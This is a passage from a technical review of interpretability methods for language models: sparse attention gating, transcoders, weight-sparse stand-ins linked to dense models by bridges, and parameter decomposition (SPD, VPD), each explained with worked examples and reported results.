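$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\bigr).$$

Here *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors that the head already uses to score links, and σ turns the score into a probability. A score of 3 opens the gate 95% of the time, and a score of −3 opens it 5% of the time. The head's output at position *i* is then

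$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where *v_j* is the information available at position *j* and *d* is the length of the key vectors. Softmax alone never gives a link a weight of exactly zero, so a penalty on its weights would leave many tiny ones that still let information through. A closed gate blocks the link completely.

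The remaining attention weights are not rescaled to add up to 1, so a head can attend to no tokens. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, and GPT-2's later heads put much of that weight on the marker at the start of the text. In the gated version, the later layers almost entirely stop doing this.

The penalty is the expected number of open gates:

$$\mathbb{E}|A| = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j).$$

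For example, 1,000 links that each open 5% of the time add 50 to the penalty. A random draw has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to calculate the weight changes. The gates add no new weights, so researchers can load a trained model directly. Some useful gates are closed at first, but Draye and colleagues found that the models recovered within a small number of steps.

### Holding the loss at a target

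With an ordinary sparsity penalty, the builder has to guess how strong it should be. Draye and colleagues choose an acceptable loss, τ, and let training find the strength:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau.$$

CE is the average cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token, θ stands for the model's weights, and *l* runs over the layers. They turn the constraint into a term with a multiplier, λ:

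$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\Bigl[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)\Bigr].$$

Training alternates between updating the weights to lower the expression in brackets and updating λ to raise it. Suppose the target is 3.50, the current loss is 3.54, and λ moves by 0.1 times the difference. λ rises by 0.004, so the next update to the weights puts slightly more emphasis on prediction. If the loss were 3.48, λ would fall by 0.002 and the next update would put slightly more emphasis on closing gates. Training therefore keeps closing gates until the loss reaches the target. When one model's loss jumped about 100,000 steps into training, the emphasis on closing gates fell automatically until the model recovered.

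### Results on two language models

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, which allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo-7B. In a 64-token text, 0.22% of the links is fewer than ten per head, compared with 64 if every position kept just one. The sparsity percentages cover only the links between positions, and the weight matrices and MLP layers remain dense.

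The sparse OLMo-7B also scored close to the original on a selection of standard benchmarks. In a smaller but better-controlled experiment, Draye and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on another 5 billion tokens, one with the gates and one without. In long documents, the sparse version found a planted fact 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense version, and a passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5%. Both versions had the extra training, so it can't have hidden a loss caused by the gates.

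### Finding smaller circuits

To test whether the sparse models were easier to explain, Draye and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for particular answers:

1. Take a prompt that the model completes correctly and a similar one that calls for a different answer. For example, one prompt describes an event that lasted "from the year 1363 to 13", and the other changes the first year to 1301.
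2. Replace one head's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second, and record how much this reduces the model's preference for the correct answer.
3. Rank the heads by this effect. Keep the top *k* and fix the others at zero or at their average activation.
4. Find the smallest *k* that preserves at least 90% of the original preference.

They did the same for individual attention links. Across two tasks for each model, the original circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many links as the sparse ones. The difference in heads was larger on one prompt that required GPT-2 to copy a letter, where the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61.

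The sparse models have less than a two-hundredth of the original links, so even a circuit that used all of them would be much smaller. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a simpler computation than the reduction in links, because both versions have the same number of heads. It also clearly distinguishes these models from Zhang's pruned models, whose circuits had no fewer nodes. Draye and colleagues compared the sparse models with the originals and not with dense copies trained for equally long, so the extra training may explain some of the smaller differences.

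The sparse version of GPT-2 also made it easier to trace how features affect one another through attention. Draye and colleagues used transcoders to identify features in both versions, then studied how "large" leads to "small" in the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads accounted for 80% of the influence in the sparse version, compared with more than forty in the original. Analyzing a prompt took minutes instead of hours because the influence through closed links doesn't need to be calculated.

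### Concentrating a single behavior

Most other work on sparse fine-tuning is meant to save computing time. For example, *SpargeAttention2* (2026) describes how to fine-tune video generators to skip 95% of their attention calculations, which makes attention 16.2 times as fast. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does aim to make circuits smaller, but for one behavior at a time.

The method removes connections between whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers. In each round, it ranks the remaining connections by their effect on the behavior and cuts up to 30% of them, starting with the weakest. It then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to restore the original model's output probabilities. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the behavior stays within five percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%.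 Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviors in each of eight language models. In 30 of the 32 cases, the circuit found after training an adapter was smaller than the one found by the best existing method for unmodified models. Across all runs, it was smaller by an average factor of 8.1. Running the same search without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so retraining accounts for most of the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning also roughly halved circuit size, so it is important to compare against a fine-tuned dense model.

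A small circuit also allows tests that would be impossible on a large one. A circuit with 13 connections has only 8,192 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and found that 11 had no smaller subset that worked.

### Whether the sparse model still explains the original

The constraint that Draye and colleagues use preserves accuracy but doesn't guarantee fidelity to the original model. A sparse model can match the original's average loss and still give different answers if it predicts some sentences better and others worse.

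They address this with an optional KL term, which trains the sparse model to match the original's probabilities, as in distillation. They say the term makes training more stable and keeps the model's behavior unchanged, but they don't report how much the two models' predictions differ. Zhang's results suggest that the training target strongly affects how closely a pruned model matches the original. After 70% pruning, a model retrained on true labels had a KL divergence of 0.72 from the original, while one distilled from the original's outputs had 0.15. A dense model fine-tuned on the same labels reached 0.75, so the labels probably caused most of the change, not the pruning.

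The sparse model can match the original's outputs without using the same algorithm. Draye and colleagues say they aren't trying to preserve the original circuit, because they want training to replace a diffuse computation with a simpler one. On two tasks, they found that 40% to 50% of GPT-2's most important heads were the same before and after training. They don't give the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how many heads they compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 10 would overlap by about 7%, but two random sets of 60 would overlap by about 42%. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

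Even ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's circuits. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during fine-tuning. The circuits changed substantially even for tasks the models had already mastered, and attention changed much more than the MLP layers. Some of this change may be measurement noise, since the attention circuits also varied more between samples of the same data. But Draye and colleagues retrain attention most heavily, so a builder shouldn't assume that it works the same way after retraining.

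In a more direct comparison by Senthil Kumar, the condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test examples, although much of this agreement could come from both being right. The circuits' ability to predict the original models' mistakes is better evidence that they behave like the originals. In the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could test this, the condensed circuits had a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for equally small circuits taken from the unmodified models.

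Results from a test of the mechanism were more mixed. The model should complete "When Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to an earlier analysis of GPT-2, certain heads identify the repeated name so that later heads avoid copying it. When Senthil Kumar swapped this signal between prompts, the answer changed as predicted 93.0% of the time in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% of the time in the unmodified GPT-2. The original may also send the signal along other connections that the swap didn't change. If so, the condensed circuit shows a real part of GPT-2's mechanism but makes it look simpler than it is. The condensed circuit also omits three of the eight known backup heads, which mainly take over when the usual ones fail.

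Draye and colleagues could help settle the question for their models with the same kinds of comparison. They could measure how often the sparse and original models agree, especially where the original is wrong, and do the same for a dense copy trained for just as long. To test the mechanism, they could keep only the heads from a sparse circuit active in the original model and see whether it gives the same answer. They could also ablate matching heads in both models and compare the damage.

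None of this is necessary if a company deploys the sparse model in place of the original, because the sparse model is then the one that needs explaining. But the company would have to check that the extra training hadn't removed anything important. Draye and colleagues kept the loss on general text almost constant, but that wouldn't guarantee, for example, that a chatbot still refuses dangerous requests.

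Deploying the sparse model also doesn't guarantee that a circuit extracted from it is correct. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiments and found evidence that the extracted circuits didn't match the sparse models' own computations.

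## Pairing a dense model with a sparse stand-in

Retraining a model to make it sparse may replace the computation that researchers wanted to understand. Some researchers instead leave the dense model untouched and train a sparser model beside it, along with a way to translate internal activations between the two. They can then change an interesting part of the sparse model, translate that change into the dense model's activations, and check whether the dense model responds as predicted. Researchers can't run this check on a student model distilled only from the dense model's outputs, because nothing ties the student's activations to the dense model's.

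### Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

The smallest stand-in of this kind replaces a single MLP layer. Because each meaningful feature is spread over many neurons, a circuit traced through an ordinary MLP layer quickly becomes too large to follow. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder is a second, wider MLP that takes the same input *x* and predicts the layer's output with only a few units active at a time:

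$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature. Training minimizes a loss that *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) writes as

$$\|\hat{y} - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

The L1 penalty in the second term keeps most features at zero. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well on sparsity, faithfulness and readability as sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations instead of computing its output from its input.

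Transcoders also make connections between layers easy to calculate. Suppose feature *i* has activation *zᵢ* and output weights *dᵢ*, and a later feature *j* has input weights *eⱼ*. Ignoring attention and normalization, feature *i* adds *zᵢ*(*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*) to the input of feature *j*. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only *zᵢ* changes with the prompt. If the dot product is 0.3 and *zᵢ* is 2, feature *i* adds 0.6.

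In a cross-layer transcoder, features in one layer help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{k \to l}\,z_k.$$

This requires many more weights. An 18-layer model needs 18 output matrices with ordinary transcoders and 171 with a cross-layer one.

A cross-layer transcoder can also omit intermediate steps of the model's computation. Suppose one MLP layer detects that *a* and *b* are both present, and a later layer combines that result with *c*. If *c* is already available at the first layer, a single transcoder feature there can detect all three and supply the outputs of both layers. One active feature then replaces two, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but the extracted circuit has one step where the model has two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit.

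### Assembling a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. They call the result a replacement model. In the full version, the transcoder's predictions replace every MLP output, while the attention heads remain. Errors can build up because each transcoder layer receives inputs that earlier ones have already distorted.

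To study a single prompt, researchers usually build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder, and add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators in layer normalization at their recorded values.
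4. Calculate how much each input token, feature and error term contributes directly to later features and to the answer. The result is called an attribution graph. The paper keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

If an MLP outputs 5 and its transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8. Adding such error terms makes the local model's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, but the 0.8 would be wrong on another prompt. Because the error terms guarantee the match, it is not evidence of fidelity. Nobody knows what the error terms represent, so any influence that passes through them remains unexplained.

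Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't show why an attention head attended to a word, only that the head carried information from that word to another. Gao and colleagues criticize cross-layer transcoders for this. They also find the fixed connections between features so noisy that researchers must trace a separate circuit for each prompt.

### How much the replacement recovers

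The full replacement model gives the fairest test of fidelity because it has no error terms to correct it. Published results vary widely. The largest cross-layer transcoder built by Ameisen and colleagues matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on their work. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used only 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process it studied, and agreement is easier to achieve on a narrow set of prompts than on varied text.

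*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], replacing all 32 of the MLPs it studied with transcoders, without error terms. It compared the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts. In the examples shown, the replacement kept the composition, the positions of objects and the general style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. A researcher could reasonably use these transcoders to study how the model arranges a scene, but not how it draws textures such as fur.

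Other measurements describe local replacement models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports three for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B:

- The transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance.
- The replacement score was about 0.8. This is the share of the influence running from the prompt to the answer that passes through features instead of error terms.
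- Completeness was about 0.95. This is the share of the influence entering each part of the graph that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on the parts that affect the answer most.

The replacement score is lower partly because a single error term disqualifies a whole path. If error terms supplied 5% of the influence at every step, a four-step path would have only an 81% chance of containing none. Neither score shows whether the features could produce the answer by themselves, because researchers calculate both with the error terms still present.

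Training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer, took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. That is a modest amount of compute, but the transcoder is much larger than the model itself. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and represents each position with 2,048 numbers, so a transcoder connecting every layer to all later ones needs about 20 billion weights. Any simplicity in the transcoder comes from how few features are active on a given prompt.

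### Bridges to a weight-sparse transformer

Transcoders keep few features active at once, but each feature can still have many connections. Leo Gao's *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues for setting weights to zero mainly because doing so guarantees sparse connections. Gao and colleagues do this by zeroing all but the largest weights in each matrix after every training update. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

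They connect such a model to an existing dense one through bridges, which they train together with the sparse model. Each bridge translates between the two models' residual streams. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer, and it has two parts:

- The encoder, *fᵢ*, turns dense activations into sparse ones. It applies a linear map and then AbsTopK, which keeps the *k* values furthest from zero and sets the others to zero. With *k* = 2, for example, AbsTopK turns (0.9, −1.4, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.9, −1.4, 0, 0).
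- The decoder, *gᵢ*, turns sparse activations back into dense ones with a linear map alone.

The sparse model still trains on predicting the next token. An additional loss measures the translation error in both directions:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h_i^{d}),\,h_i^{s}\bigr) + \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h_i^{s}),\,h_i^{d}\bigr).$$

Here $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse models' activations before layer *i*, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. (Attention and MLP layers count separately.)

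A small translation error can still do damage if it affects numbers that later layers depend on. Gao and colleagues therefore also train on hybrid passes, which start in one model and finish in the other. They run the dense model up to layer *i*, translate its activations, and let the sparse model complete the prediction. They also do the reverse. The loss compares each result with the dense model's normal prediction, $y^d$:

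$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y^{d}\,\|\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\bigr) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y^{d}\,\|\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\bigr),$$

where $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models.

Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at every layer in any combination. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, which gives 256 combinations, but only 14 of them switch models exactly once. The researchers train on these single switches as an approximation.

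These losses constrain the sparse model much more than matching the final outputs would. If the translations were perfect, each sparse layer would have to make the same change to the residual stream as the corresponding dense layer, though it could still compute that change differently.

### Editing the dense model through the sparse one

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model trained on Python code. Their procedure was as follows:

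1. Prune the sparse model to a small circuit that performs one task.
2. Choose, by hand, a channel (one number in the residual stream) that matters for the task and appears to encode a recognizable feature.
3. Record the channel's activations on the prompt and on a similar prompt that calls for a different answer, and take the difference.
4. Translate the difference through the bridge and add it to the dense model's activations. A steering strength between 0 and 1 sets how much of it to add.

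In the first test, the prompt opened a string with a double quote, and the chosen channel indicated the type of opening quote. Moving the channel toward its value for a single quote steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

In the second test, the prompt ended in "return True", which calls for a new line. The researchers used another sparse model bridged to the same dense one and moved a channel toward its value for "while True", which calls for a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the first test. They describe this as consistent with at least a partial edit.

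They plot the probabilities without stating exact values, on a scale from 0.01 to 1 for the single quote and from 0.0001 to 1 for the colon. They call the work on dense models preliminary, which seems right for two hand-picked channels in one small model. The edits are good evidence that the dense model's later layers use the translated information as the sparse model suggests, but much weaker evidence about how the dense model's earlier layers produced it.

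Another experiment suggests that dense and sparse models sometimes share a method even without bridges. In one sparse model, a circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The sparse and dense models also tended to predict the same tokens poorly, but only about as consistently as two dense models with different random starting weights. A sparse model without bridges may therefore resemble dense models in general without capturing anything specific to one of them.

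### The cost of a sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights make poor use of a GPU's fastest units, which multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other units perform only about 60 trillion.

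OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models to avoid this inefficiency. Bridges only partly avoid it, because a company can keep using the dense model but someone still has to train the sparse one. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal, to limit the compute required. They consider it infeasible to interpret a leading model fully with their method.

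### How much of the sparse model is readable

A sparse stand-in is useful only if people can understand it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested interpretability one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and showed those passages to a language model, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One weight, for example, matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

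To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, then removed it only where the description applied. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves a rise of 0.00004, the description recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should then recover very little. A description passed if it recovered at least 75%, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half the text.

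The table shows the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
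| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract states that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, a range that matches none of these columns. The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35%, which matches the results on one new sample. The share depends on the test, but on every test most of the nonzero weights had no adequate description. The sparse models were still far more readable than the dense ones, and the gap widened under the strictest test.

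These percentages may be too low, because the functions could test only nearby words. One weight that helps close strings scored −0.98 when its description could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use the eight before it. Such functions also can't easily express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". On the other hand, a passing description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't test whether training a sparse model to match a dense one makes its weights harder to describe.

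### Comparing circuits in the two models

Researchers may also want to check whether a dense model and its sparse stand-in use the same circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that the answer can depend on the method of comparison. They trained separate dense and sparse transformers, without bridges, to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from a dense model and from one with 75% of its weights at zero.

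When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, the circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. The overlap was much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them were included in the ten. When they broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.

A fixed rule for breaking ties can make two models appear to agree when they don't. Suppose we list the top ten of each model's 1,024 attention heads, but only three heads in each model have distinct scores and all the others tie. A rule that favors the lowest-numbered heads would fill the other seven places almost identically in both lists, even if the models had nothing in common. Two lists of ten heads chosen at random would rarely share even one.

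Some of their conclusions were more stable. They ranked models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints by the relative size of their circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they extracted the most compact circuits again. For two broader kinds of circuit, it also stayed the same whether they counted the query and key parts of an attention head together or separately.

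Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it, and how they compared it with others. A builder comparing a dense model with its stand-in should also break ties at random and report the overlap expected by chance.

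## Splitting a trained network's weights into simple parts

Transcoders and bridged sparse models have their own weights, so they can match the original network's activations while computing them differently. Parameter decomposition methods instead write each original weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, so the network is unchanged when all the parts are included. The difficulty is finding parts that have separate functions, because a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways and most of them reveal nothing about how the network works.

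### Grouping whole neurons

Earlier methods sorted whole neurons into groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treated a trained network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as connection strengths. It used a clustering algorithm to find groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But strong connections within a group don't establish what it computes, or whether it computes any one thing.

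MoEfication (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) splits a transformer's MLP layer into groups of neurons called experts, mainly to make the model faster. One version groups neurons that are often active together. A small extra network then selects which experts to run on each input. An MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so grouping them doesn't change the output, and errors come only from skipping experts. The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their MLP weights.

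Both methods put each neuron in a single group, so they can't sort a neuron that takes part in several unrelated computations. Splitting the weights avoids this problem because several parts can share a neuron.

### More parts than rows

The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers *u* multiplied by a row of numbers *v*. It measures how strongly the input points in the direction *v*, then writes that amount in the direction *u*. A sum of such parts can have more parts than the matrix has rows:

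$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If only one of the three inputs is nonzero at a time, each input needs only one part, and removing either or both of the other parts changes nothing.

The standard way to split a matrix, singular value decomposition (SVD), needs only two parts here:

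$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&1\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&0\\-0.5&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

But the first and second inputs now need both parts. The two splits are equally exact, and the one with more parts explains each input more simply.

Real networks can represent more features than a matrix has rows or columns. The features' directions then overlap, so removing an unneeded part usually changes the output slightly.

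### Four demands on the parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, choose among the possible splits by making four demands:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one part.

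The third demand is stricter than a test that only removes all the unneeded parts at once. Suppose one part raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both changes nothing, so that test would count both as unneeded. Removing just one shifts the logit by 2, so both count as needed under the third demand.

### From gradients to random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains it, is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Each APD part is a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes. It then keeps the *k* highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. (The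 method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also looks for rarely used directions among the weights, but it reconstructs gradients for individual examples instead of the weights themselves.)

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three problems with APD. First, it needs a lot of memory, since 100 parts take up 100 times as much space as the network. Second, it works only within a narrow range of settings, and the builder has to choose *k* without knowing how many mechanisms each input uses. Third, it uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a part, and these estimates are often inaccurate.

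Their stochastic method, SPD, addresses all three. Each part is a rank-one piece of a single matrix. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 numbers has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one part of it takes only 3,840 numbers to store. In place of gradients and a fixed *k*, SPD trains small networks to predict each part's importance, *g*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1:

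$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1).$$

A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and a part with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training makes the network with weights *W′* match the original's outputs and penalizes high importance, so the predicted importance stays high only for parts whose removal would change the outputs.

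SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model the researchers tried, including two that were too difficult for APD. These models were very small, though, and the researchers already knew which rank-one parts belonged together.

### Adding an adversary

Random removal proved too weak a test for language models. Suppose a network has 100 unneeded parts, 50 that each raise a logit by 0.1 and 50 that each lower it by 0.1. Shrinking each part by a random amount typically shifts the logit by only about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel, but removing only the 50 parts that lower the logit raises it by 5.

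The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore supplements the random removals with an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most damaging way to remove unneeded parts. Training then adjusts the parts and their importance to withstand these removals.

Requiring complete robustness to removals would be too strict. A network can tolerate small effects from unused mechanisms if they mostly cancel, but an unrestricted adversary can always make them add up. When evaluating VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals across a whole batch of texts, so it tends to find systematic faults rather than removals that happen to disrupt one text.

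VPD also discourages parts that combine unrelated mechanisms. Two mechanisms that are never active together can sometimes fit into one rank-one part, and nothing in SPD's training objective favors separating them. VPD applies a larger penalty to each use of a part the more often the network needs that part. One part needed 500 times in a batch adds about 500 × log₂(501), or 4,480, to the penalty, while two parts needed 250 times each add about 3,990 in total, so separating the mechanisms lowers the penalty.

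Finally, VPD makes the sum exact by adding a leftover matrix, equal to the original matrix minus all the parts. It treats the leftover as unneeded on every input, lets the adversary remove it, and penalizes its size.

### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not its embeddings. The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text.

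The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was, as a share of the total, when it predicted text equally well. Only the first row includes the leftover.

| Parts in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
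| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The needed parts alone reproduce much of what the model does, but removing the rest is equivalent to undoing most of its training. The second row also shows that the leftover has little effect when all the parts are present.

The adversary did far more damage by removing only parts that VPD had classed as unneeded. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so the predictions after 160 steps were much worse than uniform guessing.

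### Comparison with transcoders

In one comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD's parts or transcoders. For the same number of active units, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting units. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output separately, which favored VPD. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although it held up better when the evaluation differed from the training conditions.

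VPD has a clearer advantage when the builder allows more units. A larger transcoder tends to divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features it uses grows almost in proportion to its size. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether its capacity was half or four times that of the main version. (This test counted parts slightly differently.) Splitting one mechanism into many specialized parts would violate the third demand, because restoring several of them at once would make their combined effect too large.

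VPD can also split attention layers, which transcoders leave intact. Many of the model's attention heads attend to the previous token, and VPD traced much of this behavior to a single pair of parts that spans several heads. Removing one part of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. Analyzing one head at a time would have divided this mechanism among several heads.

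### Tracing a pronoun

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To find out how, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that preserved this prediction, even with an adversary removing other parts. They were left with 150 parts, with two main pathways:

1. The first MLP layer detects that "princess" is female, and the last attention layer moves this information to "lost". Removing one part on this pathway from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".
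2. Later MLP parts detect that "lost" is a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

They then repeated the search without an adversary, and six parts were enough. These were almost exactly the most influential parts of the two pathways. The table gives the probability of "her" when only the chosen parts are present, and when some of the other parts are restored.

| Parts chosen | Chosen parts only | Others restored at random | Others restored by an adversary |
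|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts are an incomplete explanation, even though they predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. They leave out the parts that favor other words and the parts that counteract them. Many circuit-finding methods also search without an adversary, so their circuits could be incomplete in the same way. The set of 150 parts is more trustworthy but still incomplete, since the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. It is also too large for the researchers to explain in full.

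The easier test can be misleading. In a bracket-closing task, removing the second attention layer's output parts at one position lowered the original model's probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from a circuit with no other parts present left the probability close to 1, so someone relying on that test would have concluded that the layer didn't matter.

### Editing a part by hand

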